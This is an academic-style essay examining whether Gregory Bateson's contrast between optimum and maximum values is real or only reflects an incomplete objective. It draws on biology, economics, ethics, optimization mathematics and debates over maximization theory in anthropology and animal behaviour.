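# Optimum or Maximum: Whether Bateson's Distinction Is Real or Only Reflects an Incomplete Objective

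## What Bateson claimed and what the objection says

The English anthropologist Gregory Bateson (1904–1980) held that living things can have too much of any good. Food, warmth, company and even quarrelling within a marriage each have a best amount, and an organism that gets more than this may fare as badly as one that gets less. Bateson contrasted such goods with money, which people commonly think they can never have too much of. An *optimum* is the best amount, and a *maximum* is the greatest amount.

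The standard objection is that Bateson's contrast between optimum and maximum appears only because the objective has been left incomplete. If some amount of a thing is best, it is best for something else, such as health or survival, and more of that is always better. The optimum of the first quantity is then the amount that maximizes the second. Someone who takes this view can agree with everything Bateson observed about living things and still deny that he found two kinds of value.

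Bateson, the son of the leading early geneticist William Bateson, studied natural science at Cambridge before he turned to anthropology. Harries-Jones (1995), in *A Recursive Vision*, dates his fieldwork among the Iatmul of New Guinea to the late 1920s and his work in Bali with Margaret Mead to 1936–38. From 1946 he attended the Macy conferences, where mathematicians, engineers and physiologists worked out cybernetics, the study of feedback and self-correction in machines and organisms. He later studied schizophrenia and dolphins. The Institute for Intercultural Studies identifies theories of communication and cybernetics as the common thread in his work. That background shows in both of his main statements about optimum and maximum, a 1949 essay on Bali and a few more plainly written paragraphs in his last major book, thirty years later.

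### Calcium and money

Bateson (1979) wrote in *Mind and Nature* that "there are no monotone 'values' in biology". A monotone value, he explained, either only increases or only decreases. He argued that everything good for an organism, from items of diet and temperature to entertainment and sex, has an optimum quantity. With less than that the organism goes short, and anything more becomes, in his word, toxic. His chief example is calcium, which an organism needs in its diet but which does harm above a certain amount. He thought the same was true of oxygen, psychotherapy, and probably every component of a relationship. For example, he considered a relationship dull without combat and toxic with too much of it.

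Calcium can also illustrate the terms. Daily calcium intake, x, is a *variable*, a quantity that can be larger or smaller. An *objective function* is a rule that gives each possible state one number, with higher numbers meaning better states. Let V(x) be an objective function that scores the health of a person who takes in x each day while everything else stays fixed. V is *monotone* in x if it only rises or only falls as x grows. The *optimum* of x is the amount at which V is highest, and the *maximum* of V is its value there. *Satiation* is the point beyond which more calcium adds nothing to V, whether or not still more would do harm. Unlike the other terms, which describe the shape of a curve, *regulation* refers to something a body does. It means holding a variable near some value, or within limits, by correcting departures from it, as the body does with the calcium in its blood.

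Bateson explained "monotone" in two ways that are not equivalent: the curve never reverses direction, and more is always better than less. If health rises with calcium up to some intake and then stays level, the curve is monotone in the first sense but not in the second, because beyond that intake more is no better. Bateson passed over this plateau because he went straight on to toxicity, but calcium seems to have one. The Institute of Medicine's *Dietary Reference Intakes for Calcium and Vitamin D* (2011) set an upper intake level at the point where the risk of harms such as kidney stones begins to increase. For most people this limit is roughly two to three times the recommended intake. As far as dietary guidance can tell, a person anywhere in the wide range between the two gets neither too little calcium nor a harmful amount. Calcium therefore supports Bateson's claim that there can be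 too much of it, but it gives much weaker support to his picture of a single best quantity with trouble on both sides.

Bateson also misused a term when he wrote that people value money "transitively". He meant only that they prefer $1,001 to $1,000, and so on upwards, which makes their preferences monotone. Transitivity means that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A person who prefers 1,000 milligrams of calcium to 500, and 500 to 5,000, will, if consistent, prefer 1,000 to 5,000. Those preferences are transitive but not monotone. A good with an optimum can therefore be ranked consistently, which is what the objection requires.

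The contrast with money is the weakest part of the passage, and Bateson himself qualified it. He granted that money, considered "not by itself, but as acting on human beings who own it", might also be toxic beyond a certain point, though he offered no evidence on this empirical question. He then condemned as "antibiological" the philosophy of money, the set of presuppositions by which more money is always better, and added that living things can apparently learn this philosophy.

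The concession weakens Bateson's claim more than he seems to have noticed. Calcium in a warehouse is not toxic to anybody, and a dealer would rather own 1,001 tonnes of it than 1,000. It becomes toxic once it enters a body. Calcium has an optimum and money does not only because we are counting calcium's effects on whoever takes it in, while counting money alone. If we treat the two alike, either both are monotone, meaning that more is always better, or, quite possibly, neither is. Bateson's own paragraph already contains very nearly this objection.

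Bateson also explained where at least one kind of optimum comes from. The book's next section, on size, contains a fable about a geneticist who breeds a horse twice as long, twice as high and twice as thick as a Clydesdale. The horse weighs eight times as much, since weight grows with the cube of length, but its skin has only four times the area and its windpipe four times the cross-section, since these grow with the square. It cannot stand without a crane or cool itself without hoses, and it spends its days panting. Bateson's moral was that this happens when variables "whose curves are discrepant" interact. The optimum here needs no special biological principle, because it follows from adding up several effects of size that grow at different rates, and an objective function does that adding up.

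### Four claims about the mammal

Bateson's 1949 essay "Bali: The Value System of a Steady State", reprinted in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (Bateson, 1972), describes a society that did not behave as he expected. In New Guinea he had seen rivals provoke each other into ever more rivalry, and he had come to think that people in general tend towards such escalation. In Bali it was rare. The Balinese also did not fit the assumption, common to economics and his own earlier work, that individuals try to maximize something, such as wealth or prestige. Very few had the idea of steadily increasing their property, and their neighbours partly disliked these few and partly thought them odd. Most people were careful with pennies until they had enough for a ceremony, and then spent lavishly. Bateson compared this pattern to a relaxation oscillation, in which a charge builds up slowly and then discharges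 all at once.

To say how Bali differed from a competitive system, Bateson asked which assumptions he would have to change in the theory of games that the mathematician John von Neumann had developed with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. As he described it, the players in such a game care about a single linear scale of value, in effect money. They are fully intelligent from the start, play a finite number of moves, and can go on losing for ever without dropping out. Real people differ on every count, but Bateson kept only two differences for his analysis: people can suffer "economic death", and their scale of value is different.

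His paragraph on that scale of value runs to five sentences. It holds four separate claims, which do not stand or fall together.

One of Bateson's claims is that goods do not replace one another. Calcium cannot replace vitamins, for example, and an amino acid cannot replace oxygen. If so, a surplus of one nutrient cannot make up for a lack of another, and a scale that adds up amounts, as a bank balance does, cannot describe the animal's needs. But this does not rule out maximizing, because health might depend on whichever nutrient is scarcest relative to need. A single number would then still rank every possible diet, and the mathematics of games does not require that number to be an amount of money.

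Bateson also claimed that the animal does not strive for the largest supply of each good but must keep each "within tolerable limits". This claim is about how the animal behaves, and it leaves open whether one amount within the limits is better than another. By 1979 Bateson had replaced this range with a single best amount. This matters because a system that keeps a variable within a range need do nothing while the variable stays there, but if there is one best amount, every departure from it is a loss, however small.

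The remark that too much may harm as much as too little describes only how benefit varies with amount. It could be true of a creature that had no control over its intake, swallowed whatever drifted by, and sometimes died from the excess. A creature might also hold a variable steady even though moderate excess would do it no harm. So harm from excess does not show that a creature regulates anything. Bateson claimed both that excess harms and that creatures regulate, but gave separate evidence for neither.

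Bateson ended the paragraph by doubting that mammalian preference is always transitive. He gave no example and did not return to the point. Of the four claims, only this one would block the objection outright if true, because no set of numbers can represent a preference for A over B, B over C, and C over A.

### A floor, a fine and an umpire

Some of Bateson's Balinese cases fit the calcium pattern less neatly than he may have wished. Villagers governed all dealings of the village treasury by the maxim "The village does not lose". When they sold an animal from the village herd, they could not take less than the village had actually or nominally paid for it. Bateson stressed that this rule sets a lower limit and does not tell anyone to maximize the treasury. He is right, and accepting any price at or above the limit is a real alternative to seeking the highest one. But a lower limit is not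 an optimum either, because nothing in the maxim makes a high price worse than a moderate one. The rule is evidence against describing the villagers as maximizers, but it does not support the idea that every good becomes harmful in excess.

Bateson noted that the village did seem to maximize one simple quantity, fines. A fine began small, rose steeply if the offender delayed, and became enormous if he seemed to be "opposing the village", which then also deprived him of membership. Once he gave way, the village might excuse part of the fine. "Maximize" is an odd word for this, because a village that wanted the largest possible fines would start high and forgive nothing. A penalty that grows with defiance and shrinks when defiance ends looks more like a correction in proportion to a disturbance, so Bateson's one exception may be among his better examples of regulation.

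Twice in the same essay, Bateson put his own claim in the language of maximizing. After denying that the individual or the village tries to maximize any simple variable, he wrote that they seem concerned to "maximize something which we may call stability", though he admitted that he was using the term perhaps in a highly metaphorical way. He did so again in a thought experiment about identical players, all liable to economic death, and an umpire who may alter the rules or the odds to keep them all in the game. Each player is out to win, so the umpire is in more or less continual conflict with them. The umpire strives for a steady state, which Bateson restated as trying to "maximize the chances against the maximization" of any one simple variable. Bateson then replaced the umpire with a village council made up of the players, who compete in daily life and guard the steady state in council.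 He took the principle behind the model from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who had argued that complex systems last only while something stops each variable from increasing without limit.

This is not clearly a surrender, because the word "simple" qualifies both sentences. If Bateson meant only that the Balinese do not pursue any simple variable, such as wealth or prestige, to the limit, then a complicated maximand like stability is consistent with what he said. But he was less careful a page earlier, where he called the primary value system of mammals "multidimensional and nonmaximizing", without qualification, and treated the pursuit of money or power as something that competitive settings impose on that system. A creature that maximizes stability does not fit that description. He also gave no way to measure stability apart from the conduct it was supposed to explain, so it is doubtful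 that he had identified a maximand rather than just named one.

### The objection

The strongest form of the objection starts from Bateson's own terms "toxic" and "deprived", which are comparative. To call 5,000 milligrams of calcium toxic is to judge that the organism does worse with it than with less, and to call an amount the optimum is to judge that the organism does better with it than with any other amount. Anyone who makes all these judgments consistently has ranked the possible amounts from worst to best. Under mild conditions, one can assign numbers to the ranking, with higher numbers for better amounts. Those numbers are an objective function, and the optimum is where the function has its maximum. This is close to true by definition, and it holds for any good and any organism.

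The next step is to let the function depend on all the variables that matter, including calcium, vitamins, warmth and company, and to count every cost and benefit that each one brings. The result is a *completed objective*. More of it is always better and never toxic, because anything that would make more of it worse is already in the sum. Biology's usual candidate is fitness, the expected contribution to later generations. So biology has at least one monotone value, and Bateson missed it because he looked at ingredients and never at the total. An organism that settles at the optimum of every ingredient acts exactly as it would if it were maximizing the whole.

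A defender of Bateson can answer that his examples are all things an organism takes in or undergoes, and that fitness is not. On this reading, his heading is a claim about goods, and the objection explains that claim without refuting it. But the explanation removes most of its philosophical interest. If every optimum maximizes some quantity, then Bateson's "enough is better than a feast" is good advice about feasts, but it doesn't show how living things differ from accountants.

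The objection answers every example easily, which may be a reason for caution. Economists can defend the assumption that people maximize utility in the same way. *Altruism and morality* (2025), a critical essay on that assumption, calls it strictly unfalsifiable because suitable further assumptions can make it fit any behaviour. Likewise, no observation in Bali could have shown that the villagers maximized nothing. The objection may still be right, but its success in explaining a particular case is not evidence about that case.

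No critic seems to have raised this general objection against Bateson by name. Nicholas Humphrey came close in his harsh review of the 1979 book in the London Review of Books, where he quoted Bateson's remark that the elephant is "addicted to the size that it is", but only as an example of bad prose. His main target was the thesis that evolution is a mental process, and their later letters kept to the logic of that argument. A short paragraph in Danny Reviews' March 1995 review of *Mind and Nature* comes closest. The reviewer suggested that a plant's inclusive fitness, a measure that also counts effects on the reproduction of relatives, keeps rising with the number of seeds it makes over its life, "all other things being equal". He immediately added that this might not be a counterexample, as he was not sure what a monotone value was.

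His hesitation was reasonable. A plant that makes more seeds has less material to put into each, so seed number in a real plant may well have an optimum. The clause "all other things being equal" sets that tradeoff aside and leaves only a count of offspring, which is close to fitness itself. The example works against Bateson to the extent that it treats seed number as total fitness rather than as one ingredient of it.

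How far the objection succeeds depends on what produces the optimum, which varies among Bateson's examples. The objection is correct about the giant horse, where more size seems better only if the objective leaves out heat, weight and hunger. Anyone who counts these along with strength can find the best size by ordinary maximizing. A Balinese household that has saved enough for its ceremony may stop saving because more pennies would add nothing to what it wants, even if saving them has no hidden cost. An objective function can describe that household, but the function levels off once the household has enough, so "more is always better" is false of the pennies even when the objective is complete. With regulation, the doubt is about mechanism, because a body that corrects departures from a fixed level of blood calcium may act as though it maximized health while nothing in it compares one state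 of health with another. It is then unclear whether describing the body as regulating or as maximizing ever leads to different predictions about its behaviour. If Bateson's passing doubt about transitive preference was justified, or if some goods cannot be compared at all, there may be creatures and communities for which no complete objective exists, and so no maximum that could replace the optimum.

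## How an optimum is rewritten as a maximum

The idea that a middle amount can also be a maximum is far older than Bateson. In Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle defined moral virtue as a mean between two vices, one of excess and one of deficiency. People can feel fear, anger or appetite too much or too little, and the virtuous person feels them at the right times and in the right way. But Aristotle added that "in respect of what is best and right, virtue is an extreme". For the same reason, he denied that there could be an excess of courage. A soldier with too much confidence does not have too much courage, because courage means having the right amount of confidence.

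Aristotle also used diet as an example. If ten pounds of food a day is too much for someone and two pounds is too little, a trainer will not automatically prescribe six, because the right ration depends on the eater. A ration too small for the athlete Milo might be too much for a beginner. In the terms used for calcium, each person has a different curve V(x) and so a different optimum, and the peak need not lie halfway between too little and too much.

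In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas took up Aristotle's remark in *Whether moral virtues observe the mean?*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*. He held that virtue lies between excess and defect when we consider the passion itself, but that it stands at one extreme, with excess and defect together at the other, when we consider conformity to reason. In effect, he folded the line of amounts at its best point, so that too much and too little fall on the same side. Neither he nor Aristotle thought either description was mistaken. Aristotle left the task of finding the mean to reason, as a prudent person would use it, and neither description implies that virtuous people find it by trying to maximize something.

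### Benefit, cost and a target

Suppose that x units of some good bring an organism a benefit of 10x at a cost of x². Benefit and cost both rise with every unit, so both are monotone in x, but the net benefit, 10x − x², is not. It rises from 0 at x = 0 to 25 at x = 5, then falls back to 0 at x = 10. The optimum of x is therefore 5, where the net benefit reaches its maximum of 25.

Bateson's word "toxic" applies here to any amount above 5 units, since each further unit reduces the net benefit. But an organism with 9 units still has a net benefit of 9, which is less than it would have with 5 units and more than it would have with none. The total amount does more harm than good only above 10 units.

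Biologists often use "optimum" to mean a maximum of net benefit. Vilarroya (2001), in *"Two" Many Optimalities*, defined a biological optimum as the point where benefits exceed costs by the most. He contrasted it with an engineer's optimum, a design that does its job as well as possible. Frogs, for example, strike at any small dark thing nearby, including an air gun pellet. A detector that responded only to flies would do the job better, but it might have higher costs than occasionally swallowing a pellet, in which case it would lower the frog's fitness. Vilarroya didn't measure either cost, so the example illustrates the definition but doesn't confirm it.

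The same curve has a second description. Add 25 to the net benefit and take it away again:

10x − x² = 25 − (25 − 10x + x²) = 25 − (x − 5)²

The formula now has a target of 5 and a penalty equal to the square of the distance from it, in place of a benefit and a cost. The constant 25 is added to every score, so it cannot change which amount is better. Maximising the net benefit is therefore the same as minimising the penalty for missing 5. Someone sympathetic to Bateson might prefer to talk about the target and an economist about the net benefit, but no observation could favour either of them, because they are describing the same function. Squaring also treats too little and too much alike, as Aquinas did, so 4 units and 6 units receive the same penalty.

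Little of this depends on the particular numbers. Near its peak, almost any smooth curve with a rounded top is very nearly a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance from the peak. Biologists can therefore use either description for any optimum of that kind, at least for small departures from it.

One can also find the peak by comparing the marginal benefit, which is the extra benefit per unit from a very small increase in the good, with the marginal cost, which is the extra cost per unit. The marginal benefit is 10 at every point, and the marginal cost is 2x. At x = 3, the marginal cost is 6, so the organism gains by taking more. At x = 7, the marginal cost is 14, so it gains by taking less. At x = 5, the marginal benefit equals the marginal cost, and no small change helps. The totals still differ there, with a benefit of 50 and a cost of 25.

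This condition applies to a peak inside the range of possible amounts, on a smooth part of the curve. An optimum can also be at the end of the range, so Gross, in *Maximization, Optimization and Evolution*, notes for a university course on calculus in biology, has students compare the peak inside the range with the values at the endpoints. Voluntary poverty is an endpoint because it keeps no wealth at all, yet Aquinas counted it as virtuous when someone chose it in the right manner and for the right purpose. The best amount of wealth for such a person is zero, and they balance too much against too little in deciding when, how and why to give it up.

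### One optimum, several objectives

Now suppose that the good becomes harder to get, which reduces the net benefit by 2x. The net benefit becomes 8x − x², or 16 − (x − 4)², and its peak moves from 5 to 4. Describing the problem in terms of a target gives the same result, because adding 2x to the old penalty (x − 5)² gives a total that is also smallest at 4.

But something else could have produced the original 5. A device that returns x to 5 whenever it drifts, and has no part that responds to costs, would stay at 5 after the new cost is added. An organism that maximizes −|x − 5|, which penalizes the distance from 5 rather than the squared distance, would also settle at 5 before the new cost. Afterwards, each unit of x it gives up would lose it 1 and save it 2, so it would give up everything and end at 0. If the penalty were three times as steep, each unit given up would lose it 3 and save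 it 2, so it would stay at 5.

| What determines x | No new cost | New cost of 2x | New cost of 4x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizing net benefit, 10x − x² | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Maximizing minus the distance from 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximizing minus three times the distance from 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A device fixed on 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Anyone who watched these four only under the original conditions would see the same behaviour each time. A cost of 2 per unit reveals two of them but leaves the steep penalty and the fixed device looking alike, and it takes a higher cost to tell those apart. However high a cost the observer has tried, a still steeper penalty would have kept x at 5. (When a feedback device counts as minimizing some penalty is a further question, which the control theorist Rudolf Kalman answered for an important class of linear systems in 1964.)

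The same problem arises with real organs. Gross describes a model in which arteries branch at the angle that gives the least resistance to blood flow. He writes that if actual arteries branch at about the predicted angle, this is evidence that the structure arose to meet that criterion, but not proof that no other process affects the angle. A match at one angle is like finding x at 5. It would be more informative to find vessels in which resistance and some rival criterion, such as the amount of tissue needed, favour different angles.

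### Limits and prices

An organism may also settle at 4 because it cannot get any more. Let the net benefit be 10x − x² as before, with no new cost, but let the supply run out at 4 units. At that point the marginal benefit is 10 and the marginal cost is 8, so a little more would be worth 2 per unit. This 2 is the *Lagrange multiplier* of the limit, which economists often call a shadow price. If we remove the limit and subtract 2 per unit from the net benefit instead, the organism will again choose 4. Someone who sees only the move from 5 to 4 therefore cannot tell whether the supply was limited or a cost was added.

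Kalman and Hoy (2010), in *Intuitions About Lagrangian Optimization*, worked out a case with two goods. A shopper has $60, the goods cost $5 and $4 a unit, and the shopper's utility is the amount of the first good times the square of the amount of the second. Buying 4 units of the first and 10 of the second gives the maximum utility, 400. The Lagrange multiplier is 20, meaning that an extra dollar would add about 20 units of utility, for a total of about 420.

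Kalman and Hoy wanted to warn against what they call the transformation fallacy, the belief that the multiplier turns a constrained problem into an unconstrained one with the same maximum. The method gives the right equations, but their solution is generally a saddle point, which is a peak in some directions and a low point in others. Even with the multiplier held at its correct value, the best purchase under the constraint need not be the best once a price replaces the constraint. Suppose this shopper could overspend without limit at a charge of 20 units of utility per dollar. Ten of the first good and twenty of the second would cost $130, $70 over the budget. They would bring a utility of 4,000, and after a charge of 1,400 the shopper would still have 2,600, far more than 400.

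A penalty per unit can replace the limit in the quadratic example because each further unit there is worth less than the one before. That condition fails for Kalman and Hoy's shopper, for whom buying more of both goods makes further purchases worth more. A critic of Bateson who hopes to turn every limit on an organism into a penalty and add up the penalties therefore needs an assumption about the shape of the curves. Without that assumption, the constrained maximum still exists, but the critic has to keep the constraint.

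The shopper's case also differs from Bateson's examples because neither good is ever toxic, and more of either always raises utility. As Kalman and Hoy point out, there would be no maximum without the budget. Four is the best amount of the first good only because money spent on it cannot also buy the second.

Gross teaches his biology students that evolution is generally an optimization problem, not a simple maximization problem. By optimization he means maximizing or minimizing something under constraints. For example, the laws of physics limit how large a leaf a plant can hold up to the light, and a species' history limits which traits it can develop. But an optimizer in this sense is still a maximizer, with fewer options. Bateson drew a different contrast, so a biologist could accept everything Gross says about constraints and take either side on whether Bateson's distinction is real.

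Economists have found that purchases, too, fit more than one objective. A buyer might aim to get the most utility out of a budget, or to reach a certain level of utility as cheaply as possible. Only the second aim seems to involve a notion of enough, yet *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability* (2024) proves that any finite set of purchases consistent with one aim is also consistent with the other.

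That test is the generalized axiom of revealed preference, which *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) explains. Someone who buys one bundle of goods when another costs the same or less reveals a preference for the bundle they bought. The axiom rules out any cycle of these preferences in which at least one rejected bundle was strictly cheaper than the one bought. For example, a shopper fails the test by buying A when B is cheaper and later buying B when A is cheaper. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite set of purchases passes the test, some utility function fits them all, and that this function can be one in which more of every good is always better.

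This result makes it hard to test Bateson's claim with shopping records. A consistent shopper might fall ill from more than a certain amount of bread but always have a use for more of something else. This person's purchases pass the test, so they also fit a utility function in which more bread is always better. This happens because nobody pays for bread that would make them ill, so the purchases come only from the part of the curve where more bread does no harm. To find out whether a good becomes toxic, one has to see what happens to people who get too much of it, and people who pay for each unit seldom buy that much.

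### From a ranking to a number

The functions so far were given, but the objection to Bateson starts from a ranking of amounts and has to turn it into numbers. The ranking must be transitive and *complete*, meaning that of any two options, one is at least as good as the other. If the options form a list, even an endless one, these two conditions are enough. In the construction given in lecture slides from Columbia University, the first option gets 0, and each later option in turn gets a number that puts it above, below, between or level with the options already numbered. A suitable number is always available because there is another number between any two.

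The construction fails when options vary continuously, because they cannot be put in a list. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, pointed out that completeness and transitivity do not guarantee an objective function, even with a single good, and complained that some finance textbooks assume they do. The usual remedy is to require *continuity* as well. Roughly, if one option stays at least as good as another while each moves closer and closer to a final state, it must still be at least as good when both get there. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that, for ordinary quantities of goods, every complete, transitive and continuous ranking has a continuous objective function. *An Axiom for Concavifiable Preferences in View of Alt's Theory* (2021) states the theorem in full.

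Continuity is sufficient but not necessary, since a health score that drops suddenly at some threshold is still a score. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) gives Debreu's exact condition for when a complete and transitive ranking can be written as a score. In effect, there must be a list of reference options such that, whenever one option is better than another, some option on the list ranks between them or ties with one of them.

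Some rankings fail this condition, such as one in which the smallest gain in one good outweighs any loss of another. But this matters little for a single variable like calcium. If we measure intake to the nearest milligram, the possible intakes form a list, and the objection requires only that the ranking be complete and transitive.

One can also construct an objective without meeting any conditions. If we score whatever the organism did as 1 and everything else it could have done as 0, the organism has maximized its score. This works even for someone who picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. But A then scores 1 against B and 0 against C, so the scores do not rank the three options, and they are a function of the options only if we count the menu as part of each one. Dziewulski and colleagues mention an even simpler device, a utility function that gives every bundle the same number. Every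 possible set of purchases fits it, so economists add a requirement before they test anything, such as that every bundle has a better one nearby.

The charge that the objection to Bateson is empty would be fair if the objection relied on scores of this kind. Under the new cost of 2x, nobody could assign the all-or-nothing score to 4, 5 or 0 until they had seen what the organism did. But the objection can instead use scores that don't depend on observed choices. For example, a physician can rank calcium intakes by their effects on bones and kidneys without knowing how much anybody chooses to eat.

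For a single variable, such a ranking proves the objector's main point, that some objective function has its maximum at the optimum. But the proof does not require the organism to compare anything, so it also holds for a device that can only return to 5.

Rewriting an optimum as a maximum also yields less than a completed objective. Minus the distance from 5 and minus the squared distance from 5 rank every amount of x in the same order, since both rank amounts nearer to 5 higher. Yet if 2 is subtracted for each unit of x, the first function has its maximum at 0 and the second at 4. To predict which will happen, the objector has to know how much of everything else the organism would give up to get a little nearer to 5. This is a fact about the organism that can't be derived from the original curve.

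## When the rewriting explains something and when it is empty

Critics have long complained that maximizing fits any behaviour and so explains none. Hodgson makes this complaint about his fellow economists in *Utility Maximization Is an Unfalsifiable and Inadequate Explanation of Human Behavior*. When experiments found altruism and cooperation, economists often kept the claim that people maximize and added a concern for others to the objective.

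Between the 1960s and the early 1980s, anthropologists, biologists and psychologists had much the same argument about particular farmers, birds and pigeons. These cases make it easier to see when the claim is empty.

### What villagers maximize

In the 1960s, anthropologists disagreed about whether economic theory applied outside market societies. *Formalists* thought it did, because people everywhere must decide how to use limited means. *Substantivists*, who followed the economic historian Karl Polanyi, replied that kinship, religion and politics govern how most societies produce and share goods, and that a theory of market choice misdescribes those societies. Bateson's account of Bali would have suited the substantivists.

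Robbins Burling (1962), in *Maximization Theories and the Study of Economic Anthropology*, compared what different scholars thought people maximize. Economists said utility and Freud said pleasure. The anthropologist Edmund Leach treated the wish for power as a very general motive, and the linguist George Zipf thought people minimize effort. Burling noticed that these theories share one form, and he concluded that economizing is an aspect of all behaviour, not a special kind of it. But the theories differ in how much they rule out. Someone who gives up high office for a quiet life is a problem for the theory that people maximize power, but not for the theory that they maximize satisfaction.

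The formalists Edward LeClair and Harold Schneider considered this breadth a strength. In a passage quoted in *Choice and the Substantivist/Formalist Debate* (Elardo and Campbell, 2007), they wrote that the theory of maximization "says nothing about what is maximized", and that economists who assumed people maximize profit were only applying the theory. In their view, people maximize whatever they value, so the theory could fit any society.

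Frank Cancian (1966), in *Maximization as Norm, Strategy, and Theory*, argued that the two camps were using "maximization" to mean different things. It can be a *norm* by which members of a society judge one another. It can be a research *strategy*, in which the anthropologist assumes that people are maximizing something and tries to find out what. It can also be a *theory* that people maximize a specified thing, and observation might refute that claim.

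Cancian's distinction between maximization as a norm, a theory, and a research strategy helps with Bali. Villagers disapproved of the few neighbours who steadily built up their property. Their disapproval is evidence about the norm, and it counts against the theory that the Balinese maximize wealth. But it has no bearing on the research strategy, because an anthropologist who rules out wealth can still try prestige, security, or the chance of holding a proper ceremony. Until Bateson's critics specify what the Balinese maximize, they have only a research strategy, which can be unhelpful but not false.

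Plattner (1974), in *Formal Models and Formalist Economic Anthropology*, examined a case in which somebody had named the objective. The economist Benton Massell used Schneider's data on 29 homesteads of the Turu, who farm and herd in Tanzania, to estimate how much grain each extra unit of fertilizer, labour and land produced. Fertilizer stood for cattle, and labour for wives. A firm under perfect competition buys each input until a shilling spent on any of them brings the same return. A shilling spent on a cow yielded 0.155 shillings' worth of grain and a shilling spent on labour yielded 0.150. These returns are nearly equal, as the theory predicts, but a shilling's worth of land yielded 1.95.

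Massell suggested that the community had set the prices of cattle and wives to reflect what each added to the harvest. The price of land was fixed by custom, and a man would be sensible not to sell at that price. This is consistent with maximizing, but it means Massell could count both a match and a large mismatch as signs of economic rationality. The match is also weaker evidence than it looks, because neither the estimate for labour nor the one for land differed significantly from zero. Plattner's own objection was that markets equalize returns when buyers can move freely among sellers, and Turu men could not obtain wives in that way. He wanted to know what else could have brought the two figures together.

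The usual defence against this kind of question is that people need only behave *as if* they were maximizing. Firms that happen on profitable habits stay in business, whatever their managers are thinking. Plattner's reply, taken from the economist Sidney Winter, is that competition can favour a habit only if firms stick to it, and a firm that sticks to its habits may respond badly when conditions change. The as-if description is therefore least reliable just after a change, when a prediction would be most useful.

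Plattner's best evidence was a simulation by Hugh Gladwin. Gladwin programmed imaginary house buyers with different incomes and tastes, and gave each a list of houses that varied in cost, location and appearance. All the buyers followed a strict order of priorities, and none would go above a certain price, however attractive the house. Gladwin then analysed the sales as though he did not know this, using a standard statistical model in which buyers accept a higher price for a better location or appearance. The model fitted well enough that an analyst who did not know the buyers' rules would have accepted it. Gladwin pointed out that the error might not show until the structure of the situation changed. If prices in the best areas rose above every buyer's limit, for instance, the model would wrongly predict that some buyers would pay the extra.

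A formalist can always respond by enlarging the objective, but the enlarged model may lose some of its predictions. Elardo and Campbell ask why most people grow food when they could steal it. A model in which people want only food and leisure gives the wrong answer, so its defenders add a good such as social reputation or freedom from fear of prison. Elardo and Campbell object that in the standard model people trade goods off against each other within a budget, at given prices, and nobody buys reputation by the unit. They conclude that the enlarged model is no longer the economists' model. This doesn't refute the idea of a completed objective, since a function can include reputation without a price for it. But many of the standard model's predictions depended on prices and budgets, so whoever adds reputation has to find a new basis for them.

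### Stories about bluebirds and a model of dung flies

Evolutionary biologists had a similar quarrel over adaptation, with the geneticist Richard Lewontin as the leading critic. In *Adaptation* (1978), he accepted that the fit between organisms and their environments is a major outcome of evolution, but denied that natural selection inevitably leads to adaptation. A year later, he and Stephen Jay Gould complained in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* that when one adaptive story fails, biologists replace it with another and hardly ever ask whether the trait needs a different kind of explanation, such as chance or a side effect of how the body grows.

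One of Gould and Lewontin's examples was about jealousy in bluebirds. David Barash had placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds while the resident males were away. The males were much more aggressive before their mates laid eggs than afterwards, and Barash explained that a rival can father the young only before laying. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that he had shown the same males the same model three times, so they might have learned that it was a dummy. Another team then repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds and found no such pattern. They kept Barash's explanation and suggested that replacement mates might be scarcer in their species, in which case a male that drove his mate away would risk not finding another. In effect, they had added this risk to the objective, which made the behaviour they had observed optimal.

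John Maynard Smith had already answered an earlier form of this criticism in *Optimization Theory in Evolution* (1978). He admitted that the search for functional explanations could turn into a test of ingenuity. But he argued that biologists who build optimality models take it for granted that nature optimizes, and test the model's other assumptions, such as which traits are possible, how they are inherited, and what quantity stands in for fitness. A failed prediction shows that at least one of these other assumptions is wrong.

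Geoffrey Parker's work on dung flies in the 1970s is an example of such a test. A male that mates for longer fertilizes more of the female's eggs, but each extra minute adds less than the one before, and he could spend that time looking for another female. Parker measured how fertilization increased with time and how long males spent finding and guarding each female. From these figures he calculated that a male would fertilize the most eggs per minute if he mated for 41 minutes. The males he observed mated for about 36 minutes on average.

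Parker's measurements could have given a prediction of 10 minutes or 200, so the near agreement is informative. The five-minute gap is also informative, because it suggests that he left something out or measured something badly. If a biologist closes the gap by adding a cost, somebody can measure that cost. The suggestion about eastern bluebirds could also be tested, by counting unmated females, but it was a mere story because nobody had yet counted them.

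Maynard Smith's reply is convincing about individual models, but Gould and Lewontin still have a good point about the general claim. If biologists assume optimization in every test, no number of successful tests can establish it, although a long run of successes would make it sensible to assume. (Whether natural selection maximizes fitness at all is a separate problem.) So a critic of Bateson can cite Parker's flies as evidence that mating time has an optimum because of a particular tradeoff, but they are much weaker evidence that every optimum in biology has such an explanation.

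### Values that stay the same

Psychologists who study animal learning call any outcome that makes a behaviour more frequent, such as food, a *reinforcer*. Staddon (1980) observed that if we define a class of behaviour as whatever behaviour its outcomes guide, then "reinforcement" is just a label for those outcomes. The claim that a pigeon maximizes reinforcement is then nearly empty, because it means little more than that the pigeon acts for the sake of what it gets.

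Howard Rachlin, Raymond Battalio, John Kagel and Leonard Green tried to turn the claim into a real theory in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. *Maximization theory vindicated* (Kagel, 1981), their reply to the first round of critics, states the theory in a form that evidence could contradict. Suppose an animal can divide its time between two activities, and the experimenter's arrangements determine which divisions are available. The theorist gives every possible division a number and predicts that the animal will always settle on the available division with the highest number. The numbers must stay the same when the experimenter changes the arrangements.

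That last condition is the most important, because it rules out the all-or-nothing score, which gives 1 to whatever the animal did. If the animal then chooses a different point while the old one is still available, the old scores predict the wrong choice. The condition is close to the test of whether a shopper's choices are consistent, applied to pigeons and rats.

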